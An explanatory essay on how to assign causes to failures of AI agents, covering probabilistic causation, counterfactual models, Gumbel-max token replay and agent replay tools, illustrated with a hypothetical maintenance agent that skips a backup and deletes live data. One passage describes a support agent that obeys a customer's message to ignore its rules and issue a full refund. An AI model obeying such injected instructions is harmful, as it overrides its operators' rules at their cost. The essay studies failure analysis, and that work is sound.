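In postscripts published in 1986 to his essay "Causation", the philosopher David Lewis proposed that a chancy event depends on an earlier event if it would have had a much lower chance of happening without the earlier event. Chains of such dependence link causes to their effects. Suppose an agent skips a backup, the chance of loss just afterwards is 0.30, and the loss happens. If the agent had made the backup, the chance would have been 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. On this account, the skipped backup is a cause of the loss, not merely a cause with probability 0.9. One objection is that some of these losses would have happened anyway and others would not. Lewis replied that this assumes a hidden difference between the cases, which doesn't exist if the process is really chancy.

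The statistician Philip Dawid reached a similar position by considering what can be learned from data. In *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000), he pointed out that nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient on the same occasion, so data cannot show how the two outcomes are linked. He called it fatalism to assume that both outcomes are fixed in advance, and argued that statisticians can choose treatments without assuming it. He accepted that questions about the cause of a particular outcome need counterfactuals, but warned that the answers may rest on assumptions that no data can test.

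The maintenance agent example shows how much can depend on such assumptions. The agent deletes the wrong folder with probability 0.3 under either wording of its log entry. The errors under the two wordings could occur on exactly the same occasions or on entirely different ones. So, given that the agent deleted the wrong folder under the actual wording, the probability that it would have done so under the other could be anything from 0 to 1.

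Pearl replied to Dawid that a counterfactual has testable content when the unobserved factors persist. If a patient's constitution stays the same, a claim about what another drug would have done is also a prediction of what it will do next time. This reply works for a constitution or a bug, but not for a random draw that is made afresh each time. In 1989, James Robins and Sander Greenland had proposed a different model, in which each person has a risk under each exposure instead of a fixed outcome. Their model avoids fatalism, but it gives up the definite answer about the individual that many claimants want.

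The answer depends largely on where the randomness comes from. Barbero contrasts a cannonball, whose landing point is uncertain because the law the gunner uses leaves out the wind, with a silver atom in a magnetic field, which many physicists think is unpredictable in principle. With the cannonball, there is a fact about how a slightly different shot would have gone. A language model's random draws usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, so they are more like the cannonball. But an investigator who changes the prompt still has to decide how the old draws apply to the new prompt.

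### Equations with several possible results

An equation can allow for chance by listing the possible outcomes, and it doesn't need to include their probabilities. For example, the equation for a coin can give "heads or tails" if someone tosses it and "in the pocket" if nobody does. Halpern suggested such models in 2000, and Barbero was among those who later worked out their logic.

These models need a rule for which results to keep in a counterfactual. In one of Barbero's examples, Bob tosses a coin, it lands heads, and Alice, on a distant planet, does not jump. If the coin's equation takes Alice's jump as an input, the model implies that the coin might have landed tails had she jumped. Barbero prevents this absurdity by requiring the modeller to specify which variables directly affect which others. Under Beckers's rule, a variable keeps its actual result if all its direct causes keep their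 actual values. Otherwise, it can take any result its equation allows.

He then defines dependence so that an outcome depends on an event if the outcome might have been different under some alternative to that event. In his example, a patient receives one of two treatments, each of which sometimes works, and does not recover. The patient might have recovered with the other treatment, so the failure to recover depends on the choice of treatment. By the same reasoning, the loss of data depends on the skipped backup.

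Dependence alone still does not count Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle breaking, since Billy's rock would certainly have broken it if she had not thrown. Beckers therefore defines a cause as an event on which the outcome depends in some suitably simplified model. He reasons that a causal model is only the simplest one that fits the data so far, and that the true model may allow more possibilities. Simpler structures with looser equations therefore remain plausible.

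Simplifying a model means removing one variable's direct influence on another and letting the affected equation return any result that the first variable could have produced. This is allowed only if no indirect route remains between the two variables and the actual values of the remaining direct causes still guarantee the actual result.

In the rock example, the bottle's equation is BS = max(SH, BH), where SH and BH record whether Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit. Removing BH gives

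BS = 1 if SH = 1, otherwise 0 or 1

Suzy's rock did hit, so the new equation still guarantees that the bottle shatters. If she had not thrown, SH would be 0 and the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. The same method does not work for Billy, because removing SH from the bottle's equation would leave only BH, which was actually 0, and the equation would not guarantee that the bottle shatters. Under every permitted simplification, whether the bottle shatters does not depend on Billy's throw, so his throw is not a cause.

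Beckers says that his new definition agrees with his earlier one on all the examples he discussed in the earlier work. The new definition improves on the earlier one when Suzy does not throw and the model includes a variable for her accuracy, because it no longer counts her failure to throw as a cause of the shattering.

The word "might" makes the test very easy to pass. Even if nine backups in ten were unreadable, skipping a backup would count as a cause of the loss, just as the deletion does. The word also creates a problem when an agent reads its whole transcript before each action, because every earlier entry is then arguably a direct cause of every later choice. If the log entry had been worded differently, the agent would have chosen the folder afresh and might have chosen correctly, so the wording counts as a cause of the loss. The modeller can avoid this only by leaving the wording's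 influence out of the model, which requires already knowing that the wording had none. Beckers plans to add probabilities in later work.

### Raising the probability

Under the simplest probabilistic definition, a cause makes its effect more likely than it would otherwise have been. A well-known counterexample comes from Deborah Rosen and was published by Patrick Suppes in 1970. A golfer's shot hits a branch and bounces into the hole. The branch caused the ball to go in, even though hitting a branch makes a ball less likely to go in.

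An agent can be in the same position. Suppose there is no backup, and the agent can delete temporary files with either a script that picks the wrong folder 30% of the time or a more reliable tool that does so 5% of the time. It chooses the more reliable tool, which deletes the wrong folder. The choice lowered the chance of loss from 30% to 5%, but the loss still came about through it. Rosen's defence was that describing the event more exactly raises the probability, since a ball that hits this branch at this angle and speed is likely to go in. But a description with enough detail plays the same role as the noise terms.

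A definition based on raising probabilities can also count too many causes. In the earlier example, two agents each tried to delete a table of customer records. If each command has a 10% chance of timing out, the probability of losing the table is 0.90 with only the clean-up agent's command and 0.99 with both. The migration agent's command raised the probability of the loss, so the definition counts it as a cause, even though the table was already gone when the command arrived.

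Fenton-Glynn handles both problems by combining probability raising with the Halpern–Pearl method of freezing variables. Let c be what actually happened, c′ an alternative, and φ the outcome. W is a set of variables off the path from the candidate to the outcome, frozen at their actual values w. Z′ is any selection of the variables on that path, with actual values z, and "do" marks an intervention. Then C = c is a cause if, for some choice of W and c′,

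P(φ | do(C = c, W = w, Z′ = z)) > P(φ | do(C = c′, W = w))

and this holds for every selection Z′, including the empty one.

For the careful tool, the investigator freezes the skipped backup and the fact that the script deleted nothing. The chance of loss is then 0.05 with the careful tool and 0 with the script. The chance with the careful tool rises to 1 if the investigator also freezes that tool's error, so the choice of tool is a cause. The choice may still have been right, but that is a question about blame. For the migration agent, the investigator freezes the fact that its command deleted nothing. The chance of loss is then 0.90 with or without the command, so the command is not a cause.

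In the maintenance run, the chance of loss is 0.30 with each error and zero without it, so both errors are causes. The order of the steps makes no difference here, but it does when the jumps are unequal, at 0.21 and 0.70. The approaches disagree about the skipped backup when backups are unreliable. The probabilities in the last column assume that the agent deletes the wrong folder.

| Unreadable backups | Noise terms | Beckers | Fenton-Glynn |
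|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cause | Cause | Cause (1 against 0) |
| 1 in 10 | Cause with probability 0.9 | Cause | Cause (1 against 0.1) |
| 9 in 10 | Cause with probability 0.1 | Cause | Cause (1 against 0.9) |

Under Fenton-Glynn's definition, the wording of the log entry is not a cause of the loss, since the chance of loss is 0.30 either way. But any increase in that chance is enough, so a wording that raised it to 0.301 would count as a cause. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, the definition also gives wrong verdicts in some cases of voting and overdetermination. In 2022, Fang proposed a repair that takes account of what actually happened before calculating the probabilities.

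### Finding such causes by computer

Christel Baier and her colleagues apply probability raising to Markov decision processes, in which a policy chooses actions and chance decides which state follows. Their definition, in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (2022), treats a cause as a set of states. For every policy that can reach the set, the probability of the effect must be higher in runs that pass through the set than in runs overall:

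P(effect | cause) > P(effect)

This is the global version. The strict version applies a similar test to each state in the set separately. The two versions give different results in the maintenance model (with reliable backups) for the set containing "backup skipped" and "backup made, wrong folder deleted". The agent reaches one of these states with probability 0.51, and the runs that do so end in loss with probability 0.09/0.51, or about 0.18. This is more than 0.09, so the set is a global cause, but it is not a strict cause because its second state is harmless.

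A follow-up, *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (2022), describes this as type-like causality because it does not require a run in which the effect actually occurred. An engineer can therefore use it to find dangerous states before anything goes wrong, but it is not enough for an investigator who has a single run that passed through two such states.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues adapt Fenton-Glynn's definition to Markov chains, in which the policy is already fixed. They translate the model, the failure and the conditions for a cause into logical constraints, and the solver Z3 searches for states that satisfy them. In their small example, a car must climb out of a valley. It fails with probability 0.345 after passing through one state and with probability 0.15 without passing through it, so the solver identifies that state as the cause.

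The printed formula does not quite match this calculation. It gives the probability of reaching the candidate state, provided that failure is possible from there, which is 0.5 instead of 0.345. The verdict on the car is the same. In other models, though, a state that the system often visits could pass the test even if the system rarely fails from there.

The case studies were the full version of the car problem, a simulated lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot. The simulators were deterministic, so the researchers added random noise. In one F-16 scenario, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to about 1,400 feet within a time limit and without breaking safety limits. The solver identified a state at 1,293 feet from which failure was certain. The aircraft had climbed fast, and the autopilot's sharp correction took the G-force outside the limit. Of the three alternative states, two did not lead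 to failure and the third led to it with probability 0.19.

The solver was slow on large models, taking about 2 hours 40 minutes to search an F-16 model with 13,842 states. Merging similar states and then splitting them only where necessary cut this to under 7 minutes. Deep models with few branches were harder than shallow ones with many, which is discouraging for agents that take hundreds of steps. The method also requires a complete list of states and their probabilities, which nobody has for an agent whose state is a long transcript. The cause it found for the F-16 is a state that turbulence helped to produce, so an investigator would still have to work out which decision, if any, led to that state.

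### Estimating instead of searching

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, published in September 2026 by Rafal Urbaniak, Sam Witty and colleagues, returns to noise terms but replaces the yes-or-no verdict with an average. Halpern's definition asks whether freezing some set of variables reveals that the outcome depends on the candidate. The new score, Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), measures how often this happens when the set is random. A computer estimates it by repeating these steps:

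1. Draw a set of noise terms.
2. Draw a set of suspected causes that includes the candidate, and a set of other variables to freeze at their actual values.
3. Draw alternative values for the suspects.
4. Run the model twice with the same noise terms, once with the suspects at their actual values and once with the alternatives.
5. Score 1 if the outcome occurs in the first run but not in the second, and 0 otherwise.

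The PCI score is the average multiplied by the probability that a random set of suspects includes the candidate. Under certain conditions, an analyst can use a version of the score for a known set of noise terms to recover exactly the causes that meet Halpern's definition.

In the main example, a bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men who apply for a loan, and rejects everyone it does not check. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without checking it. Her gender gets a PCI score of 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Gender scores higher because the analyst freezes the fact that she did not fail a credit check. If the analyst freezes nothing, gender scores 0.210 and credit 0.240.

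If the analyst tests the maintenance errors one at a time and freezes nothing, both get the same score. That score is 1 if the analyst uses only noise terms that fit the recorded run, and 0.3 with fresh noise, because fixing one error then leaves the other to chance. When one backup in ten is unreadable and the noise terms fit the run, the skipped backup scores 0.9 and the deletion scores 1. Now suppose the analyst adds a variable for whether a readable backup exists and freezes it in half the draws. Making the backup cannot help in those draws, so the skipped backup's score falls to 0.45, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the run.

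The researchers' results show the same sensitivity. When the toxicology report finds cyanide in the desert traveller, the poisoner scores 1/3 and the shooter 5/24. In a variant where the dose is fatal only one time in ten, the poisoner's score drops to 5/24 because the variant has an extra variable that the analyst can freeze. The researchers present the drop as a sensible response to a less reliable poison, but the calculation takes it as known that the dose was fatal on this occasion, so it doesn't use the one-in-ten figure. The score would drop just as far if the dose were fatal 99 times in 100.

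The shooter's score is also deliberate, because Urbaniak and colleagues think a preempted cause should keep some responsibility. The Halpern–Pearl definition gives it none. An engineer looking for weaknesses may want to know about the migration agent's wrong command even though it deleted nothing, but a score that gives that agent a share of responsibility would mislead a court asking who destroyed the table.

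PCI is faster than an exact search for causes. In a test based on the rock-throwing example, the exact search ran out of time at 17 variables, while PCI could handle at least 73 within an hour. With 89 variables, PCI still identified the right causes 85% of the time. It can miss a dependence that appears only when the analyst holds a rare combination of variables fixed. It also needs a causal model that can run twice with the same noise terms, and somebody has to build that model for an agent based on a language model.

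## What would have happened with the same luck?

An evaluator can run the maintenance agent twice with the same luck using three short equations. For a real agent, they have to find out what the luck was and then decide how it would have applied to a different action.

Pearl divides the calculation into three steps. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a backup would have saved the data in the maintenance run:

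1. Infer the noise. The agent made both errors, so U₁ and U₂ were both below 0.3.
2. Change the action. Set Skip to 0 and leave the other equations alone.
3. Recompute. U₂ is still below 0.3, so the agent deletes the wrong folder again, but Loss = min(0, 1) = 0.

The first step usually narrows the noise only to a range, so the answer may be a probability. Suppose a clearer log entry at step 1 would have cut the chance of deleting the wrong folder from 0.3 to 0.2, and that with this entry the agent errs if U₂ is below 0.2. We know from the recorded run only that U₂ was between 0 and 0.3. Two thirds of that range is below 0.2, so the loss would still have happened with probability 2/3, compared with 0.2 under fresh randomness. The remaining 1/3 is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the harm would not have happened without the act (here, writing the unclear entry), given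 that both occurred.

### Why the data do not fix the answer

The figure of 2/3 depends on the equation for the clearer entry. If the agent instead errs when U₂ is above 0.8, it still deletes the wrong folder 20% of the time. But a value below 0.3 can't be above 0.8, so the clearer entry would certainly have saved the data. An evaluator couldn't tell the two equations apart even by running the agent a million times with each wording.

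*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows the same problem with four possible outcomes. The paper's sampler lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random point, and returns the outcome whose segment contains it.

| Outcome | Probability with the actual action | Probability with the other action |
|---|---|---|
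| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Outcome 2 happened, so the point was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the other action, outcome 2 moves to the segment from 0 to 0.25 and outcome 3 takes 0.25 to 0.5, so outcome 3 would have happened. But if the programmer had put outcome 4 before outcome 3 on the line, outcome 4 would have happened. The order of the segments doesn't affect how often each outcome occurs.

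Oberst and Sontag prove that, for any noise model that matches the probabilities, averaging the counterfactuals over all recorded runs gives the new policy's expected result. A method can therefore predict the average perfectly and be wrong about every individual run, so checking the average doesn't show whether the individual counterfactuals are right.

### Gumbel-max models and stability

Oberst and Sontag's solution is to choose a particular noise model, the Gumbel-max model. It gives every possible outcome j its own noise term gⱼ, and the outcome that occurs is the one with the largest value of

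log pⱼ + gⱼ, where gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the probability of outcome j, and the uⱼ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. This rule picks outcome j with probability pⱼ. A different action changes the pⱼ but not the gⱼ. The evaluator can infer the noise by drawing sets of gⱼ at random and discarding those that don't reproduce what happened.

The order of the outcomes no longer matters, and the model has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i happened, and write p′ for the probabilities under the other action. Outcome j could have happened instead only if

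p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

In other words, the change must favour j relative to i. In the four-outcome example, the ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so stability excludes outcome 3. The Gumbel-max model gives outcome 2 a probability of about 0.77 and outcome 4 about 0.23.

Stability assumes that whatever made the actual outcome happen would still have favoured it under the other action. This is plausible, but no data can test it. With only two outcomes, stability determines the answer and gives the 2/3 for the clearer log entry. With more than two, several stable models can give different answers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Gumbel-max model is the only choice if each option's score is its log-probability plus independent noise from one common distribution. Psychologists have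 long used such models for human choices, but that is not evidence about how a particular server or customer behaves.

Even a stable model can give answers that look wrong. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) describes a system with three states and one action. From state 0, it moves to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 or to state 2 with probability 0.6. In the recorded run, it moved from state 0 to state 1. Where would it have gone from state 1 instead?

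| Next state | Fresh luck | Same luck, no assumptions | Same luck, Gumbel-max | Same luck, stability and monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

The Gumbel-max model raises the probability of state 2 because the recorded step is evidence about the noise. The step produced state 1, so neither state 0 nor state 2 had a very high noise term. This makes it less likely that noise would put state 0 ahead of state 2, which has the higher probability.

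Lally and colleagues object that the system could have reached state 2 in the recorded run and didn't, so the record should not make state 2 more likely. They add an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity, which has two parts. The outcome that happened must be at least as likely in the counterfactual as it would be with fresh luck. Any outcome that could have happened but didn't must be no more likely than with fresh luck. In the example, the second part means the probability of state 0 can be at most 0.4 and that of state 2 at most 0.6. The two must add up to 1, so they are exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

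These are also the probabilities with fresh luck. Any other answer would have to raise one of the two probabilities, which the assumption rules out, so the recorded step doesn't affect the answer here. Someone who believes that the same hidden factors influence both steps has a reason to reject the assumption. Lally and colleagues allow for this and give formulas with and without each assumption.

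### Bounds over every compatible model

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a noise model can calculate the range of answers across all of them. Let p be the probability of what actually happened at a step, and q the probability of some outcome after a different action. The noise values that produce the actual step have a total probability of p, and those that would produce the other outcome have a total of q. The counterfactual probability is the share of the first group that also belongs to the second. Without further assumptions, it can be anything from

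max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) to min(1, q/p)

If the agent makes the backup, q is 0 for the loss, so the data survive in every model. For the rewording that leaves the chance of deleting the wrong folder at 0.3, p and q are both 0.3, which gives the earlier range of 0 to 1. If p and q are both 0.9, the range is 0.89 to 1. The bounds are therefore informative about predictable steps but can be useless for rare ones, and harm often begins with something the agent rarely does.

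Lally and colleagues measured the average width of these ranges in several simulated tasks, leaving out outcomes that every compatible model excluded. In a grid world, assuming stability and monotonicity narrowed the ranges less than making the agent's moves more predictable did. When the agent usually moved in the direction it chose, the average width was 0.10 without the assumptions and 0.08 with them. In a much more random version, the widths were 0.65 and 0.55.

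The choice of noise model also affects which changes seem to be improvements. In the more random grid, Lally and colleagues looked for policies that would have done better in recorded runs, then scored each policy under the least favourable compatible model. The policies averaged −81 when chosen with the bounds and −230 when chosen with the Gumbel-max model.

All of these calculations assume that the evaluator knows the transition probabilities, meaning how likely each next state is after each action. Oberst and Sontag show how an incomplete model of these probabilities can mislead. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and hid blood glucose and diabetes from the model that learned from the records. A new treatment policy seemed better than the doctors' policy, and in 10% of the cases the model implied that a patient who died would probably have lived under the new policy. In reality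 the new policy was worse. The record of one such patient showed why, because the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Although the counterfactual was wrong about this patient, it helped to find the fault in the model.

In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) later extended the bounds to probabilities estimated from a limited number of runs. They put a confidence interval around each transition probability and found the lowest and highest counterfactual probability over every set of values inside the intervals and every compatible noise model. In one grid world, a better policy had a true average score of 333. The lower and upper bounds on its counterfactual score averaged 183 and 398 with data from 10,000 runs, and 241 and 389 with data from a million.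 With exactly known probabilities, they were still 249 and 387. More data can remove the uncertainty about the probabilities but not about the noise model. The intervals also don't account for a missing variable such as glucose.

The extended method also finds the smallest number of actions that would have to change to raise the expected score to a chosen threshold, whichever compatible model is true. Lally and colleagues describe this as a robust analogue of an actual cause, because it does not require knowing the noise terms. In one grid run, the agent walked into a fire. Changing only its second move, so that it headed back towards the start, avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the method instead altered the move that led into the fire, and over 60% of paths reached the goal. Which move an investigator should blame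 therefore depends partly on whether the standard is avoiding the fire or reaching the goal. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many actions had to change.

### Same-luck counterfactuals for language models

A language model makes a random choice for every token, so a run contains thousands of noise terms. But the sampler is software, so an evaluator can design it to record them. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a Gumbel-max sampler and store the state of the random-number generator at each token. To produce a counterfactual, they change part of the text, let the model recalculate its probabilities, and choose each later token using the noise from the same position in the original run.

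In the simplest example, the model can choose only token A, with probability 0.6, or token B, with probability 0.4, and it chooses A. A change to the earlier text then raises the probability of A to 0.7. With fresh luck, the model would choose B 30% of the time, but with the same luck it must choose A again, because the change made A more likely and B less likely. If the change had instead lowered the probability of A to 0.5, the model with the same luck would still have chosen A with probability 5/6.

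The effect also appears in longer text. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If they replace blue with purple and keep the same noise, the next sentence has the same form but mentions lavender. If they let the model continue with fresh noise, it starts a different sentence.

Starting the generator from the same seed is not enough to keep the noise the same. If the evaluator feeds the edited text back to the model as input, the next token gets the generator's first random number, which originally went to the first token of the answer. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, for example by keeping only the top few, and Chatzi and colleagues note that the sampler may then no longer satisfy stability.

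When nobody stored the noise, an evaluator can infer it from the text. Ravfogel and colleagues do this one token at a time. They draw a random winning score for the token the model chose, draw lower scores for all the other tokens, and subtract the model's score for each token, which leaves the noise. If the counterfactual text is longer than the original, they use fresh noise for the extra tokens. The method produces only one of the many sets of noise terms that could have led to the text, so an evaluator needs to repeat it many times. It also requires the model's probabilities for every possible token at each step, not just the one it chose.

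Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to test techniques for editing models. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome. They took 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences, let the original model continue each for up to 25 tokens, and regenerated the continuations from the edited model with the inferred noise. The subjects had nothing to do with the Louvre, but the text still typically changed by 10–15%, even though this edit was the most precise of the techniques they tested. Steering, which alters only a tiny fraction of a model's parameters, still had considerable side effects. When they compared Llama 3 before and after training it to follow instructions, the regenerated text changed an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that small differences in tokens quickly add up to differences in meaning. An agent's transcript can be thousands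 of times longer than 25 tokens.

### When the same token means something else

The noise affects which tokens are chosen, but an investigator usually cares about what the agent did, and the same token can stand for different actions. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a text adventure. An agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. An investigator wants to know what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the token noise makes "2" more likely again, so the agent's caution with the bear becomes evidence that it would have been reckless with the lion.

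The maintenance agent could have the same problem if it picks folders by number from a list. Suppose a change at step 1 reorders the list. The noise that led the agent to the wrong folder now makes it more likely to pick whichever folder has that number, which may be the right one.

Pona and colleagues add a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious or courageous. They then calculate the counterfactual in three steps:

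1. Infer the noise behind the meaning of the observed action, not behind its tokens.
2. Use that noise to work out how likely each meaning is in the new situation.
3. Choose an action that fits the resulting meaning, giving more weight to actions that the model would ordinarily choose.

An evaluator can do this by sampling from the model, without seeing inside it, although it takes many samples. The meanings can come from an expert's categories or from another language model.

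In a test on 250 short biographies, Pona and colleagues altered GPT2-XL to write about women instead of men and checked whether the person's most likely profession also changed. It changed in 40% of cases with token noise and in 4% with their method. In a similar test on the emotions in Reddit comments, the most likely emotion changed in 32% of cases with token noise and in 2% with their method. When a language model chose the categories, the Reddit figures were 54% and 27%.

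These results give the method only limited support, because the test measures whether it preserves the chosen category, which it is designed to do. Nobody can observe the true counterfactual to check the method against it. The choice of category can also determine the answer. If an investigator classes the mistaken deletion as "careless", the method makes other careless actions more likely after a change in the prompt, whether or not they lose data. If the category is "deletes live data", the method makes the loss itself more likely. Choosing a category raises the same difficulty as choosing the variables in a causal model, and an investigator should be able to defend the choice before seeing the result.

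### When the paths diverge

The further a counterfactual run departs from the recorded one, the less we can infer about it from the record. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact condition for when the record adds no information. If none of the states that could have followed the actual step could follow the changed one, the counterfactual probabilities under the Gumbel-max model are identical to those with fresh luck.

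This happens because each possible next state has its own noise term, so a recorded step gives information only about the noise terms of states that could have followed it. If a maintenance agent had moved the files to another provider instead of deleting them, it would have seen different screens and different errors, and an evaluator could learn nothing about them from the noise inferred from the deletion. The calculation still produces an answer that appears to be about this run.

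The luck of the run still matters at that point. Lally and colleagues show that stability and monotonicity impose no restrictions when the two sets of possible states don't overlap, so the wide bounds from p and q apply again. The Gumbel-max model gives one figure within those bounds because it assumes that separate outcomes have independent noise. That assumption is false if one hidden fault, such as an overloaded network, would have affected both providers.

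Kazemi and colleagues propose restricting the search for better actions to paths on which the record still has some influence. Their strictest version requires influence at every step, and looser versions require it at least once in every k steps. Restricting the search has a cost, as their three simulations show:

- In a 4 × 4 grid, the agent had fallen into a dangerous square at the third step. No permitted path did better until k reached 7.
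- In an epidemic with one infected person, the agent had done nothing for seven steps. Vaccinating that person at the start would have ended the epidemic, but the search found this only with the restriction removed.
- In a sepsis model, a patient who was still in treatment at the end needed only k = 3 for the best result, while a patient who died needed a much looser restriction.

The changes that would prevent a disaster are often the ones that would make the run differ most from the recorded one. An investigator can therefore be fairly sure that a different first action would usually have led to a better outcome, but still have little evidence about what it would have led to on this occasion.

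Language models usually give almost every token some probability, so they rarely meet the exact condition at the level of tokens. As a result, the recorded noise keeps influencing the text even after the situation has changed completely. As the bear and the lion show, that influence may have nothing to do with what the agent is deciding.

### What control of the seed settles

An evaluator who runs the model and its sampler can save the random number generator's state at every token. They can then recover every noise term instead of inferring it, including the terms for tokens that had zero probability in the original run. They can also read the sampler's code to see how the noise determines each choice. If the arithmetic repeats exactly, and the tools are deterministic or also draw their randomness from saved generators, only one counterfactual run is possible.

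These conditions often fail. A model provider may not give users the noise or the full token probabilities, and rounding on a busy server can change which token is chosen when the choice is close. The seed also controls randomness only in the software that uses it. It doesn't determine how a customer would have answered a different question, so for that step the evaluator must again rely on bounds or assumptions.

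Even complete knowledge of the noise can give an answer that nobody should care about. Suppose the sampler lays the tokens on a line in order of their ID numbers. Renumbering the vocabulary would not change how often the agent does anything, but it could change whether the clearer log entry would have prevented this loss. There is still a fact about what the software would have done, but it depends on an arbitrary numbering that has nothing to do with the quality of the log entry.

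The length of the text has a similar effect. Suppose the original rewording, which leaves the chance of deleting the wrong folder at 0.3, makes the log entry one token longer. If the generator continues from token to token, every later choice uses the random numbers of the next position. The choice of folder then gets an unrelated draw, so there is a 70% chance that the exact replay will show the data surviving. In that case, an evaluator who followed the software exactly would wrongly conclude that an irrelevant word caused the loss. Giving each step its own random stream prevents this shift, but it does not help when the same token comes to mean something else.

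Another safeguard is to try many harmless rewordings and see whether the result keeps changing. If it does, the exact replay is not good evidence that the wording mattered. Averaging over the rewordings gives a steadier figure, but only because it replaces this run's luck with fresh luck. The figure then describes how often harm follows from that point.

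## What does rerunning an agent from a given step measure?

Investigators often cannot recover the luck of a particular run. It is usually easier to put the agent back at a chosen step, let it carry on many times with fresh luck, and count how often the harm happens:

1. Restore the files, tools and messages to their state just before step k.
2. Let the agent draw its action at step k again, or replace that action with a chosen one.
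3. Let the agent continue to the end, and record whether the harm occurred.
4. Repeat all this K times.
5. Compare the rate of harm with the rate in some comparison case, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

Suppose an evaluator reruns the maintenance agent 50 times from just after the skipped backup. If 15 reruns end in loss, the estimated chance of loss is 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.44. More reruns would narrow the interval, but the meaning of the estimate depends on what the evaluator changed and what they compared the reruns with.

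### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, offers five kinds of intervention at a step:

| Intervention | Example in the maintenance run |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action from the same policy | The agent chooses a folder again |
| Force a chosen action | The agent deletes the temporary files |
| Replace a tool's output | The list of folders marks the one with live data |
| Edit the earlier messages | The log warns that there is no backup |
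| Change the model from that step on | Another model chooses the folder and writes the report |

The tool also reports how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the paper gives no figure for this.

Shah looks for causes with the first kind. The evaluator keeps everything before step k as it was, redraws the action, and measures how far the rate of harm falls below that of the recorded run. The recorded run ended in loss, so

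effect of step k = 1 − P(loss | action k redrawn)

| Step redrawn | Chance of loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (backup skipped) | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 2 (wrong folder deleted) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 (report written) | 1 | 0 |

Redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2, so the 0.91 measures more than the effect of the skipped backup. If the agent had first greeted the user, redrawing the greeting would also have an effect of 0.91, because both errors would again be left to chance. Shah warns that, because of this confound, the size of an effect can't show where the cause was. Measuring a step's direct effect would require keeping the randomness in the later steps the same in both cases, which Shah leaves for future work.

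The tool instead selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which is the last step where redrawing could still have prevented the failure. In Shah's main example, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Redrawing the refund step changes little because the agent has already decided to pay, so the tool selects the decision, which seems right.

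In the maintenance run, the rule selects the deletion but not the skipped backup, which was just as necessary for the loss. An engineer who looked only at the selected step would fix how the agent chooses folders and might leave the server without backups. The rule identifies when the loss became certain, so the last of several necessary errors will always look decisive.

The error the rule selects can also change with the number of reruns. Suppose a first error cuts the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1 and a second cuts it to 0. With 20 reruns from just before the second error, about two will succeed, which is usually too few for the interval to exclude zero, so the rule selects the first error. With 200 reruns, about 20 will succeed, which is enough to exclude zero, so the rule selects the second.

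Shah validated the method only on synthetic models where the right answer was known. In one, the middle of three steps settled the outcome, and Shah's tool identified that step. In another, the outcome required two errors together, and the effects of the single steps added up to more than the total effect, as 0.91 and 0.70 do here. Shah's tool has a separate Shapley estimate for such cases. The demonstrations used mock tools, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. These tests don't show how well the rule works on a long run by a real agent.

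### Following the chance of success

A different method looks at how the chance of success changes from one step to the next. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the prefix value as

V(hₜ) = P(success | hₜ, with B − t steps left)

where hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t, and B is the maximum number of steps. The drop at step t is

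Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

The prefix value of the maintenance run is 0.91 at the start, 0.70 after the skipped backup and 0 after the deletion. Shah's effects are the same numbers, each moved one step later. But the prefix value drops by 0.21 at the skipped backup and by 0.70 at the deletion, and a greeting at the start would not change it, so subtracting consecutive prefix values removes the confound.

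Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop the decisive step. They also divide each drop by the starting value to get shares that add up to 1. Here the shares are 0.23 for the skipped backup and 0.77 for the deletion. Like the jumps, these shares depend on the order of the steps.

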